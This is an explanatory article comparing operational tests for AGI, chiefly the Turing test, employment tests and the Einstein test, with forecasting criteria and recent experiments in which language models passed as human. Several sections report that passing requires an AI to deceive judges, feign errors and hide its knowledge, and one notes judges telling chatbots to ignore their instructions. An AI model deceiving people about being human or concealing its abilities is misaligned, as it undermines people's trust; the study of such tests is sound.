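# Operational tests for artificial general intelligence: the Turing test, the employment test and the Einstein test compared

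## What an operational test for AGI must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of job, such as playing chess. Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The term caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too focused on narrow projects such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return to the original goal of broadly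 capable machines.

The term has since spread into company charters, investment decisions and regulation without an agreed meaning. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that when the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia linked the arrival of AGI to the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, neither named a definition or a test. An operational test can avoid this problem by replacing a verbal definition with a stated procedure that has a pass condition and a judge. Much of the argument is about three families of test: holding a conversation as a human would, doing a remote worker's job, and making a scientific breakthrough that the training data does not contain.

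### Why a verbal definition does not decide the matter

Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that defining AGI as a system "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort are meant. Two people can accept the definition, fill those gaps differently, and reach opposite verdicts on the same machine.

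Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several definitions of AGI. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed under definitions based on graded levels of ability, psychological testing, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions it remained undecided because there wasn't enough evidence that the systems could replace workers. One person did all the scoring, and newer models might well score differently, so the individual results matter less than how much they varied between definitions.

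The same split appears in the current dispute over whether language models are AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that they already were, because the models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early figure in the field, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet first. Musser reports both views in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. More facts about the models would probably not resolve the disagreement, because one side cares about the breadth of what a system can do and the other about how it came to be able to do it.

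Small changes in wording also shift forecasts substantially. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which experts' median forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. Their median forecast for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, was 69 years later, in 2116.

### Performance and generality

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an influential framework from Google DeepMind, reviews nine earlier definitions and separates two properties that the term "general intelligence" combines. These are performance (depth), which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality (breadth), which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A pocket calculator, for example, has superhuman performance but almost no generality, while an early chatbot would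 attempt nearly any task but did many of them badly.

The framework grades performance in levels and sorts systems at each level into narrow and general. These were its placements when it appeared:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing tasks through an online marketplace |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
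| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The language models of 2023 were "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, so they ranked as "Emerging AGI". Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by "AGI".

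They also took positions on some disputed points. In their view, a system should be judged by what it can do, not by whether it thinks or feels as a human does. AGI requires the ability to learn new tasks but not physical skills, though these add to generality. A system qualifies once someone has demonstrated its abilities, even if nobody puts it to work, because law or public opinion might keep a capable machine out of use.

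The framework's two columns are a crude measure of breadth. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have criticised it for treating generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out their alternative, a scale of five grades that ends with a system able to do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap, which is that they did not specify the tasks or the share of them that a system must master. Their framework provides a scale for reporting results, but somebody still has to design the test.

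### The parts of a test

The designer of an operational test for AGI must specify five things: the task, the human comparison group, the pass condition, the judge and the conditions of access.

Researchers disagree about which tasks a test for AGI should use. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work, which suggests testing systems on jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) explicitly concerns human-level AI and leaves economic value aside. The two criteria can give different results because some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional understanding, have no clear market price.

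Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill being tested, so its English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people. Burnell and colleagues, in a later Google DeepMind framework that divides cognition into ten faculties, prefer a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice matters most for rare skills. A program that translates Finnish clumsily will outperform nearly everyone in a representative sample outside Finland, but almost no professional Finnish translators.

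The designer must then set a pass condition, which specifies how well a system must perform, on how many tasks and how reliably. Morris and colleagues expected the required share of tasks to be very high but short of 100%, since people are generally intelligent even though each of them fails at many tasks. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for forecasters, warns that the date at which machines can do 100% of jobs may be very different from the date for 99.999%, because a few unusual jobs such as "underwater basket weaving" could remain unautomated for uninteresting reasons. Burnell and colleagues note that a model's results can vary wildly when it repeats the same task, so the designer must also decide whether one success in several attempts is enough.

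Somebody must also decide whether the system has passed. Some tests rely on a person's impression, and others on an examiner with a marking scheme. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. Aguilera Briones would also record who wrote the criterion and who gains from the verdict. A company's material interest weakens its criterion as a public standard, though it does not make the criterion wrong.

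The conditions of access cover what the system may know and use. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test questions, because repeating answers from the training data shows little about a model's ability. They also recommend giving the human sample the same instructions and tools as the machine. The harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act, can greatly change the result. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. The AGI Society reports that it scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, so whether it met a pass mark of 80% would have depended on the adapter.

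### False passes and false fails

A test can produce a false pass, in which a system meets the pass condition without having general intelligence, or a false fail, in which a system has general intelligence but does not meet the condition.

Chess is the classic example of a test that machines passed without having general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Machines later overtook the best human players but still could do almost nothing else. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells the episode as a lesson in humility. Newell and colleagues had acknowledged that chess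 might yield to a trick, one that was to human thought as the wheel is to the leg, but they saw no sign of one.

Examinations written for people can lead to the same mistake. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do much of a lawyer's other work, and the exam's usefulness depends on that connection, which it does not test. Mitchell warns in Scientific American that the connection need not hold for a machine with the same score, because the machine may be reproducing its training data.

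False fails tend to come from requirements that have little to do with intelligence. If a test includes assembling a model car, a system that matches people at every intellectual task but cannot control a robot arm will fail it.

Passing a test is a necessary condition for AGI if every AGI would pass, so a fail rules AGI out. It is a sufficient condition if only an AGI could pass, so a pass proves AGI. Necessary conditions are easier to find. Morris and colleagues observe that testers can show a system falls short of a given level by identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. No list of successes can show with the same certainty that a system has reached that level, because it might fail the next task. Morris and colleagues think that if testers kept adding new tasks to a broad enough benchmark, the remaining failures would eventually be too unusual to matter in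 practice.

Passing a real test is rarely strictly necessary or sufficient for being AGI, so it helps to treat the result as evidence and work out how strong it is. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 systems are AGI, and that 90 of those 100 pass a test. If 20% of the other 900 also pass, that adds 180 false passes, so a pass raises the probability that a system is AGI from 10% to 33% (90 out of 270). If only 2% of the others pass, there are 18 false passes, and a pass raises the probability to 83% (90 out of 108).

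The same number of AGIs pass in both cases, so all the improvement comes from fewer other systems passing. Getting more AGIs to pass would help very little. If all 100 of them passed while the false-pass rate stayed at 20%, the probability that a system that passes is an AGI would be 36%. In both cases, a fail lowers the probability that a system is an AGI to about 1%.

The probability someone assigns before the test also matters. With the test that has the higher false-pass rate, someone who began at 50% ends at 82%, and someone who began at 1% ends at about 4%, so two people can accept the same result and still disagree widely. Nobody knows the true rates, because there are no confirmed AGIs to try a test on, and the false-pass rate can rise once a test becomes famous and developers start building systems to pass it.

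One remedy is to require a system to pass several tests. Two independent tests, each with the 90% and 20% rates, would together pass 81% of AGIs and 4% of other systems, so passing both would raise the probability that a system is an AGI from 10% to 69%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because a single trick may let a system pass both.

Whether a false pass or a false fail is worse depends on how the test is used. As Aguilera Briones points out, a rule can reasonably tolerate false passes if it is meant to trigger safety precautions early, but not if it settles a public claim that AGI has arrived and regulation or contractual rights depend on the result.

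### Why forecasters need a rule

Forecasters ran into these problems early because they score their predictions. A forecast that gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 can't be scored without a rule for deciding whether it has arrived. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's standard for a good question is the "clairvoyance test". *‘Operationalizable’ questions* explains that a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and give a definite answer. "When will AGI arrive?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what you meant by AGI.

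Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares the resolution criteria of its questions to a legal contract. Readers should be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether an outcome meets the criteria. If two careful readers understand a question differently, one of them is likely to get a bad score through no fault of their own.

Its question on the first "general AI system" is an example of such a contract. A single unified system must pass as human for two hours with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and average at least 90% on a broad test of knowledge, among other things. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* reproduces the wording. The system must pass the conversation "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*,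 a copy of the question on another forecasting site, accepts a direct demonstration, a majority vote of the question's author and two experts, or a credible statement from the developers, so a company could settle the question without a demonstration.

The median Metaculus forecast for this question was April 2033 in February 2026 and November 2030 later that year. By then, a companion question with easier criteria, on the first "weakly general" system, had a median of September 2027. "The Metaculus date for AGI" is therefore ambiguous unless the question is specified.

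In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that anyone can settle beyond dispute tend to be about small things, while the ones policymakers care about are large and vague. Tetlock suggests asking a cluster of small questions whose answers each shift the odds on the large one a little. Forecasting questions can also produce a kind of false pass, which *Best practices for question writing* calls a "spurious resolution". Its example is a question about deadly incidents in the South China Sea that was meant to capture military conflict but could be settled by a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat.

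### Three families of test

Some proposed tests put a robot in everyday life. In the coffee test, it must enter an unfamiliar house and work out how to make coffee. In the robot student test, it must enrol at a university and earn a degree. The three families of tests compared below don't require a robot body in their usual forms.

Conversation tests descend from the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A human judge holds a conversation, usually by typing, and tries to tell the machine from a person. Versions differ in how long the conversation lasts, how much the judge knows about AI and how hard the judge tries to expose the machine.

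Work tests go back to Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, who wanted to replace Turing's game with an "employment test" based on jobs people are paid to do. In the remote-worker version, the system does a job through a computer, as a person working from home would. The comparison group is people who do that job for a living, and the judge decides whether a client would accept the result.

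Discovery tests set the bar at the level of a great scientist. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed the Einstein test, in which a system receives only the knowledge available before a famous discovery and must make the discovery itself. The test's validity depends mainly on restricting what the system can access, because any later text in the training data could give away the answer.

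## The Turing test and its stricter versions

The conversation test began as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", with which Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He declined to settle that question by studying how people normally use "machine" and "think", because the answer would then depend on an opinion poll. He instead asked a question about a parlour game, which he thought was closely related and much less ambiguous.

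### The imitation game

In the first version of the game, all three players are human. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. C questions both and must then say which is the man. A tries to mislead C, while B tries to help. They type their answers so that C can't identify them by voice. If C asks about hair, A can describe a woman's haircut. B can insist that she is the woman, but A can type the same thing.

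Turing then put a machine in A's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when the game was played between a man and a woman. This comparison is the closest the paper comes to a pass condition, and it has no fixed error rate. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 40% of the original games, the machine does well enough when they decide wrongly in about 40% of its games.

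Later in the paper, a man plays B opposite the machine. In most versions since then, the judge decides which of the two is human instead of guessing their sex. This is the three-party Turing test. In the two-party form, the judge talks to one hidden partner and decides whether it is a person. Turing pointed out that the game without B was already in common use as the oral examination.

### The five-minute forecast

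In the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He presented this as a conjecture that might suggest useful research, and he didn't claim that any machine reaching this level would be thinking. An interrogator who guesses is right half the time, so one who is right 70% of the time can still often tell the difference.

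People have nevertheless turned Turing's forecast into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges in five minutes. The organisers of a 2014 event in London relied on that rule when they announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, having convinced 33% of its judges that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Turing expected a harder version, with no questions barred, to take much longer. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance.

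### Why Turing chose conversation

Because the conversation is typed, a machine doesn't lose for lacking a body, and the interrogator can still raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two numbers and a move in a chess position. The players may boast about their strength or beauty, but the interrogator can't demand a demonstration.

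Follow-up questions help an interrogator tell understanding from memorised answers. Turing imagined an interrogator examining a machine on a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A machine relying on a memorised commentary would soon run out of answers, because each question depends on the previous answer. Examiners question students in the same way to find out whether they understand something or have learnt it "parrot fashion".

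In the imitation game, the judge chooses the task after the programmers have finished, so they cannot build a machine for a single known task, as chess programmers could. The breadth of the test therefore depends on what the judge asks, and five minutes of questions about hobbies and the weather test little beyond small talk.

### The objection that the test rewards deception

A machine that always told the truth would fail the test as soon as the judge asked whether it was a machine. To pass, a machine also has to hide its strengths. Turing expected it to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. In his sample conversation, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

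One reply is that sustained deception takes intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes this point in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), where he and Kapor argue opposite sides of a wager on the Turing test. The human players can draw on their own lives, but the machine must invent a life story and keep it consistent under questioning, which most people would find very hard.

That is a good reply for a long interview. In a short one, a false identity can make the task easier, as Eugene Goostman's did, because a judge will forgive a foreign 13-year-old for clumsy English and gaps in general knowledge. A very capable system might also fail the test because its developers had trained it to be honest. An anonymous trader on the prediction market *AGI When?* argues that nobody will train an AI to lie as much as a rigorous test requires.

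### The lookup-table objection

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine with no intelligence at all could pass the Turing test. In his example, programmers write down every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. Its replies would be as good as the programmers could make them, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the conversations.

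Block's lookup table would be too large to build. If a judge has 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, there are 10<sup>81</sup> possible sequences after 27 turns, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10<sup>80</sup>). Block knew this, but he was arguing against the idea that intelligence is the ability to produce sensible replies, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is.

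Block's table for a long test would be too large to build, though, so a real machine that passes one must produce at least some of its replies in another way. It might still have a smaller stock of prepared answers to the questions that judges usually ask. Those answers would cover a much larger share of a five-minute test than of a two-hour one, and a larger share when judges ask predictable questions.

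### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. In its thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rule book for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. Chinese speakers outside pass in questions and receive fluent answers. The person is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but understands none of the conversation.

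Many critics reply that the person is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. His critics think that the memorised program could understand Chinese even if the person running it did not. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

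Turing had already responded to a similar challenge from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that in its most extreme form this standard would leave each of us unable to know that anyone else thinks. He said that people instead follow a "polite convention" that everyone does, and he saw no need to solve the mystery of consciousness before running the test.

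Searle's argument is weaker when the Turing test is used as a test for AGI, because he allows that the room converses as well as a Chinese speaker. Morris and colleagues, for instance, judge a system by what it can do, so under their approach a room that could match people at every intellectual task would be AGI whether or not anything in it understood.

### Human quirks

The opposite worry is that the test could fail an intelligent machine because it doesn't resemble a human. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The islanders' philosophers decide that something can fly if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters and bats fail this test, although both can fly.

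French thought that a judge could expose any machine that had not lived a human life. The judge might ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. People answer such questions from associations they have built up over years and can't fully explain. The judge could put the questions to a sample of people before the test, then look for the player whose answers differ from theirs. Because this method would also expose an intelligent machine with different associations, French concluded that the game tests specifically for human intelligence.

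Turing called an early form of this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble us if someone builds a machine that plays the game well. In effect, he defended the test as a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one, so a machine that failed might still be able to think.

Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who bet against Kurzweil, based a prediction on a similar idea. Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they know about bodies, perception and emotion never gets into books. A clever judge would therefore be able to identify a computer that had learned by reading. This now looks too pessimistic for short conversations. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that language models, which learn largely from text, have passed as human in conversations of five and 15 minutes. A two-hour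 interview with a judge who had prepared French's questions would test Kapor's argument much better.

Researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary of an article in *Science*. The article argues that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still influences how people discuss AGI.

### The Loebner Prize

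Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, paid for the first regular Turing test competition, which began in Boston in 1991. Its judges knew that some of their conversation partners were programs. This ruled out the easiest kind of false pass, in which a program fools people who have no reason to suspect it.

The early rules were lenient in other ways. Each player had a single topic, and the organisers told the judges not to use "trickery or guile". The first winner's topic was whimsical conversation, so a judge could take its irrelevant replies for jokes. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber described in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) how three judges mistook a woman who was an expert on Shakespeare for a computer. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about the subject.

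The organisers lifted the restriction on topics in 1995, which made it harder to win with a program built for one subject. Conversations lasted from about five minutes to about 25, depending on the year.

The Loebner Prize awarded a bronze medal every year to the most human-like program, even if all the entries were poor. Loebner reserved a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that judges could not distinguish from a person in typed conversation, and a gold medal and $100,000 for one that could also handle sound and images. The separate medals prevented another false pass, because a program could not win silver just by beating the other chatbots. No program had won silver or gold when the contests stopped after 2019.

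The Loebner Prize competition has ended, but its silver medal is still used as a forecasting criterion. The Metaculus question on the first "weakly general" AI requires a system to pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls this the hardest of the question's four criteria because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the system fail. The question was still open in July 2026.

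Tying a forecast to a particular contest has proved awkward. Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) as "ambiguous". By December 2024, another Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had closed to new forecasts with the community at 60% and was awaiting resolution.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kapor bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stakes are $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. Turing had left many details open, so the two men had to agree on a procedure, which *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out.

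A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat, and those two members choose a third person with a middle-ground position. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours. All four candidates may invent their life histories. The foils must not have machine-enhanced intelligence, so nobody can narrow the gap between them and the computer by giving them AI assistance.

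The computer must then meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), the computer's median rank equals or exceeds the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

The long interviews guard against programs that can pass as human for only a few minutes. The ranking guards against lenient judges. A judge gives a separate verdict on each candidate and could call all four human, so a computer might meet the first condition only because the judges were lenient. To meet the second, it must also compare well with actual people.

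Three judges are a small sample, however. Suppose each judge independently has a 30% chance of mistaking the computer for a human, the error rate in Turing's forecast. At least two of the three would then make that mistake in about 22% of trials. Kurzweil's rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how to combine the results. This computer would meet the first condition in 52% of sessions if one success in three were enough, but in only 1% if it had to succeed in all three. The committee would have to choose a rule before a session began.

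Kurzweil did not accept that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he posted a transcript to show the program's weaknesses and expected a long period of dubious claims that a machine had passed.

As of December 2026, there is no report that either man has conceded or that they have changed the rules. The rules can be changed only if they prove inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intent. Any committee member can call for an early session by raising the money for it. The final session is due in 2029. Matthew Barnett (2020) put the bet to Metaculus forecasters in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

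### Barnett's adversarial test

Barnett also wrote the Metaculus question on the first "general AI system", and that question's test includes a two-hour conversation. He later came to think its definition was out of date and wrote a stricter test for a separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022).

"Long" means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours, which again rules out a brief performance. "Informed" means that all the judges and human players have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. This is meant to prevent the AI from passing because the judges don't know what to look for. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to unmask the AI and the human players do their best to show that they are human. In an ordinary contest, a bored or playful person may seem mechanical,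 which can let the machine win. The test can also use media other than text, which may give judges more evidence than they would have in Turing's game.

The pass condition is looser than these requirements suggest. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human players. With five human players, half the judges need to rate the AI as more human than only one of them. The AI could pass even if the other half correctly identified it as the machine, whereas judges guessing at random would identify it only one time in six. The condition is much harder to meet with a single human player, because half the judges must rate the AI as more human than that person. An organiser could make the test easier by recruiting more human players.

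The question resolves when someone publishes a credible report of a pass and the Metaculus administrators accept that the test was well designed. It was open in October 2025, with an estimate of May 2029, and there is no sign that it has resolved since. The older "general AI" question on Metaculus was still open in December 2026, with an estimate of 15 April 2030.

Even a perfectly run adversarial test may not measure what forecasters care about. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecast by the group Samotsvety, points out that experts might still be able to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy. An AI that passed might also change little, because of regulation or because it cost more than human labour. AI researcher Andrew Ng's "Turing-AGI Test", discussed in *Issue 334* of his newsletter, is closer to these economic concerns because the judge assesses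 several days of work.

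## Experiments in which language models passed as human

Researchers have run many Turing tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These tests were shorter than the two-hour interviews that Kurzweil, Kapor and Barnett called for, which nobody is known to have run.

Some of the first experiments used the two-party form of the test, in which a judge chats with either a machine or a person. In a 2024 study by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took the model GPT-4 for a human in 54% of five-minute chats. However, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) note in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that judges took the real people for human 67% of the time. This makes it unclear whether GPT-4 passed. A three-party test removes this ambiguity, because a machine that wins half its games has done as well as its human opponents.

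### The San Diego experiments

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports three such experiments. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses before collecting data, released the first results as a preprint in March 2025 and published the full study in PNAS in May 2026.

The first experiment used 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego. The second repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human player. The judge questioned both players on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one they thought was human and why. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The typical conversation had only eight messages, about four from each side.

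The four AI systems tested were GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. ELIZA served as a check on the judges, because if they couldn't tell that ELIZA was a machine, a pass by a better system would mean little.

Jones and Bergen told every language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. They also supplied recent news and details that the human players would know, such as the current psychology courses. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt, with instructions to reply as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. This prompt had been the best of five tested in a preliminary trial.

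The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| System | Both groups | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

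The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not score significantly higher than ELIZA with either group of judges. When the models had no persona, the undergraduates could tell both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa from people, but the Prolific judges could not do so reliably.

The undergraduates may have done better because they had more in common with the human players and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. They still judged GPT-4.5 with its persona, rather than a fellow student, to be the human in more than two-thirds of games.

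Five minutes might be too short, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 Prolific participants and 396 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

### What the judges asked and relied on

Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate judges typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick, such as telling the chatbot to ignore its instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may just have been better judges. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Models can easily imitate writing about being in love or feeling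 the wind on one's face because they train on a great deal of it.

When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited style (27%), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. One of the better clues was that a player didn't know something any AI would know, which meant the player was probably human. To pass, a modern language model therefore has to hide most of what it knows, not just the skill at arithmetic that Turing expected a machine to hide.

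### How a machine can seem more human than a person

Judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in nearly three out of four games. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each player with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and a model can fit their idea of a human better than a particular person does.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a machine should never outperform people on a Turing test, and that a score above 50% is therefore a sign of a badly run experiment. A perfect imitation would win half its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so the judges were responding to a real difference between it and people but misreading it. Anyone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time.

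That doesn't make the experiment faulty. Jones and Bergen point out that people also vary in how human they seem, so one person might regularly beat another at the same game. They add that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. Turing asked only how often the interrogator decides wrongly, and by that standard GPT-4.5 passed with 73%.

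### Passing because the experiment was small

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges are not significantly better than chance at spotting it. This condition is easier to meet in a small experiment.

Whether a machine passes can depend on the number of games played. If judges pick a machine as the human 44% of the time, it scores six percentage points below chance. The usual test divides this shortfall by the standard error, which is 50 points divided by the square root of the number of games. The result, z, has to fall below about -1.64 for the score to count as significantly worse than chance. With 100 games, the standard error is 5 points and z = -1.2, so the machine passes. With 1,000 games, the standard error is 1.6 points and z = -3.8, so a machine with the same score fails.

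LLaMa's result with the undergraduates was close to this example. It won 49 of 108 games (45%), which gives z = -0.96 and counts as a pass. At the same win rate over about 320 games, it would have failed. The ELIZA check doesn't solve the problem, because an experiment large enough to fail a machine that wins 18% of its games can still be too small to fail one that wins 45%. GPT-4.5's pass is much more reliable because its score was significantly above 50% in both groups.

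A better rule would set the lowest acceptable score in advance and require the data to rule out anything worse. If the limit is 40%, the machine that scored 44% has a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 54% after 100 games and 41% to 47% after 1,000. The small experiment is then inconclusive and the machine passes in the large one, which reverses the earlier verdicts.

### An experiment that followed Turing's instructions

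Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand tried to follow Turing's 1950 paper as closely as possible. The model they tested, OpenAI's older GPT-4-Turbo, failed badly. Unlike Jones and Bergen, they also ran the original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, because Turing had made it the standard of comparison. They completed 37 games of each kind.

The judge sat in a separate room with two laptops, one for each player. Participants practised beforehand and had to answer a question to show that they understood their role. There was no time limit. Turing had said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines, so the researchers kept people from the computer science and philosophy departments out of the games with the computer.

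Judges identified the computer in 36 of 37 games (97%) but identified the man in only 16 of 37 games between people (43%). To pass, the computer had to fool the judges about as often as the man did. Games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average and games between people lasted 24, which suggests that the judges found the computer easier to identify.

### Why the results differ

The two teams used different models, prompts, judges and settings, so no single difference can be shown to have caused the gap.

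Temtsin and colleagues say the five-minute limit in earlier experiments cut the questioning short. Only four of their 74 games ended within five minutes. Length didn't predict whether their judges were right, but the judges made only one mistake in all the computer games, which is too few to show whether length mattered. The 15-minute San Diego games are better evidence because they lasted about as long as the average Canterbury computer game, and LLaMa still won 56% of them. It had won 65% of the five-minute games with Prolific judges, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little, but they remained far from 97% accuracy.

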